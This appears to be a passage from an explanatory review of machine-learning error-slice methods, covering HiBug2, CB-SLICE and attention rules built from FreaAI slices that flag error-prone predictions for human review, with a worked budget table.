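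These are overall scores, so they don't show how much the weak slices improved or whether other groups got worse, as some did slightly in the smaller test with 20 new images. Chen and colleagues also didn't compare HiBug2 with picking the images on which the model was least confident, a method that needs no tags or rules. The results are good evidence that weak slices can help people choose training data, but much weaker evidence that the tags explain the failures.

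Konforti and colleagues built CB-SLICE, a program that gives explanations based on the model's own concepts, but they leave connecting those explanations to repairs for future work. To test the connection directly, researchers could retrain one model using the explanation and another using only the list of weak images, then compare the two on every slice.

### Sending weak cases to a person

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and stop relying on it for cases where it often fails. *Automatic Generation of Attention Rules For Containment of Machine Learning Model Errors* (Ackerman, Bendavid and colleagues, 2023) describes how to build rules that flag such cases. A person can then review the flagged predictions, or the system can replace them with a fixed default.

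One approach starts with slices from FreaAI, a program that trains a decision tree on each combination of up to three features to separate the model's errors from its correct predictions. It keeps each tree's final groups if they are large enough, have unusually low accuracy and pass a significance test. FreaAI may return several thousand overlapping slices, which together cover too much of the data for anyone to review.

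The user therefore sets a limit, such as 10% of cases. The most successful method adds one slice at a time, choosing the one with the best ratio of newly covered errors to newly covered correct predictions, and stops before the total exceeds the limit. The result is a list of conjunctions joined by OR, which the researchers call an attention rule.

They illustrate the choice of budget with a model that makes 50 errors on 1,000 cases. The last column assumes that reviewers correct every error they see.

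| Budget | Cases flagged | Errors among them | Error rate among flagged cases | Share of all errors | Remaining error rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37 | 13 | 35% | 26% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 99 | 21 | 21% | 42% | 2.9% |

With the smaller budget, reviewers find an error in about one of every three cases. The larger budget adds 62 cases but only eight errors, or about one in every eight.

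Replacing flagged predictions with a default is riskier. The model is right on 24 of the 37 cases flagged under the smaller budget, so a default must be right on at least 25 to improve on it. Reversing the model's yes-or-no answers on all 37 would raise the number of errors from 13 to 24.

Ackerman and colleagues tested their methods on four datasets, including the census incomes and a set of credit card defaults. They compared the rules with simpler approaches, such as flagging the model's least confident predictions. Rules from FreaAI slices got the best combined scores on three of the four datasets, but 60% of that score depended on how many errors the rules covered in the data used to build them. The rules' advantage shrank on new data, and the researchers suspect the rules fit the original cases too closely.

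The rules are also easier for people to interpret than a confidence cutoff. A reviewer who knows that a case was flagged for "self-employed AND recently moved" can look for problems common to such people, but one who knows only that it was flagged for "confidence below 30%" has no hint of what to check. This advantage shrinks as the program combines more slices, even if each one is short.

A short rule is enough to send an application to a member of staff, even if nobody knows why the model fails on such applicants. Ackerman and colleagues didn't test what happens when people review the flagged cases. A reviewer who sees only the data the model used may do no better than the model, but one who can phone applicants and ask about their income might correct many of its errors.
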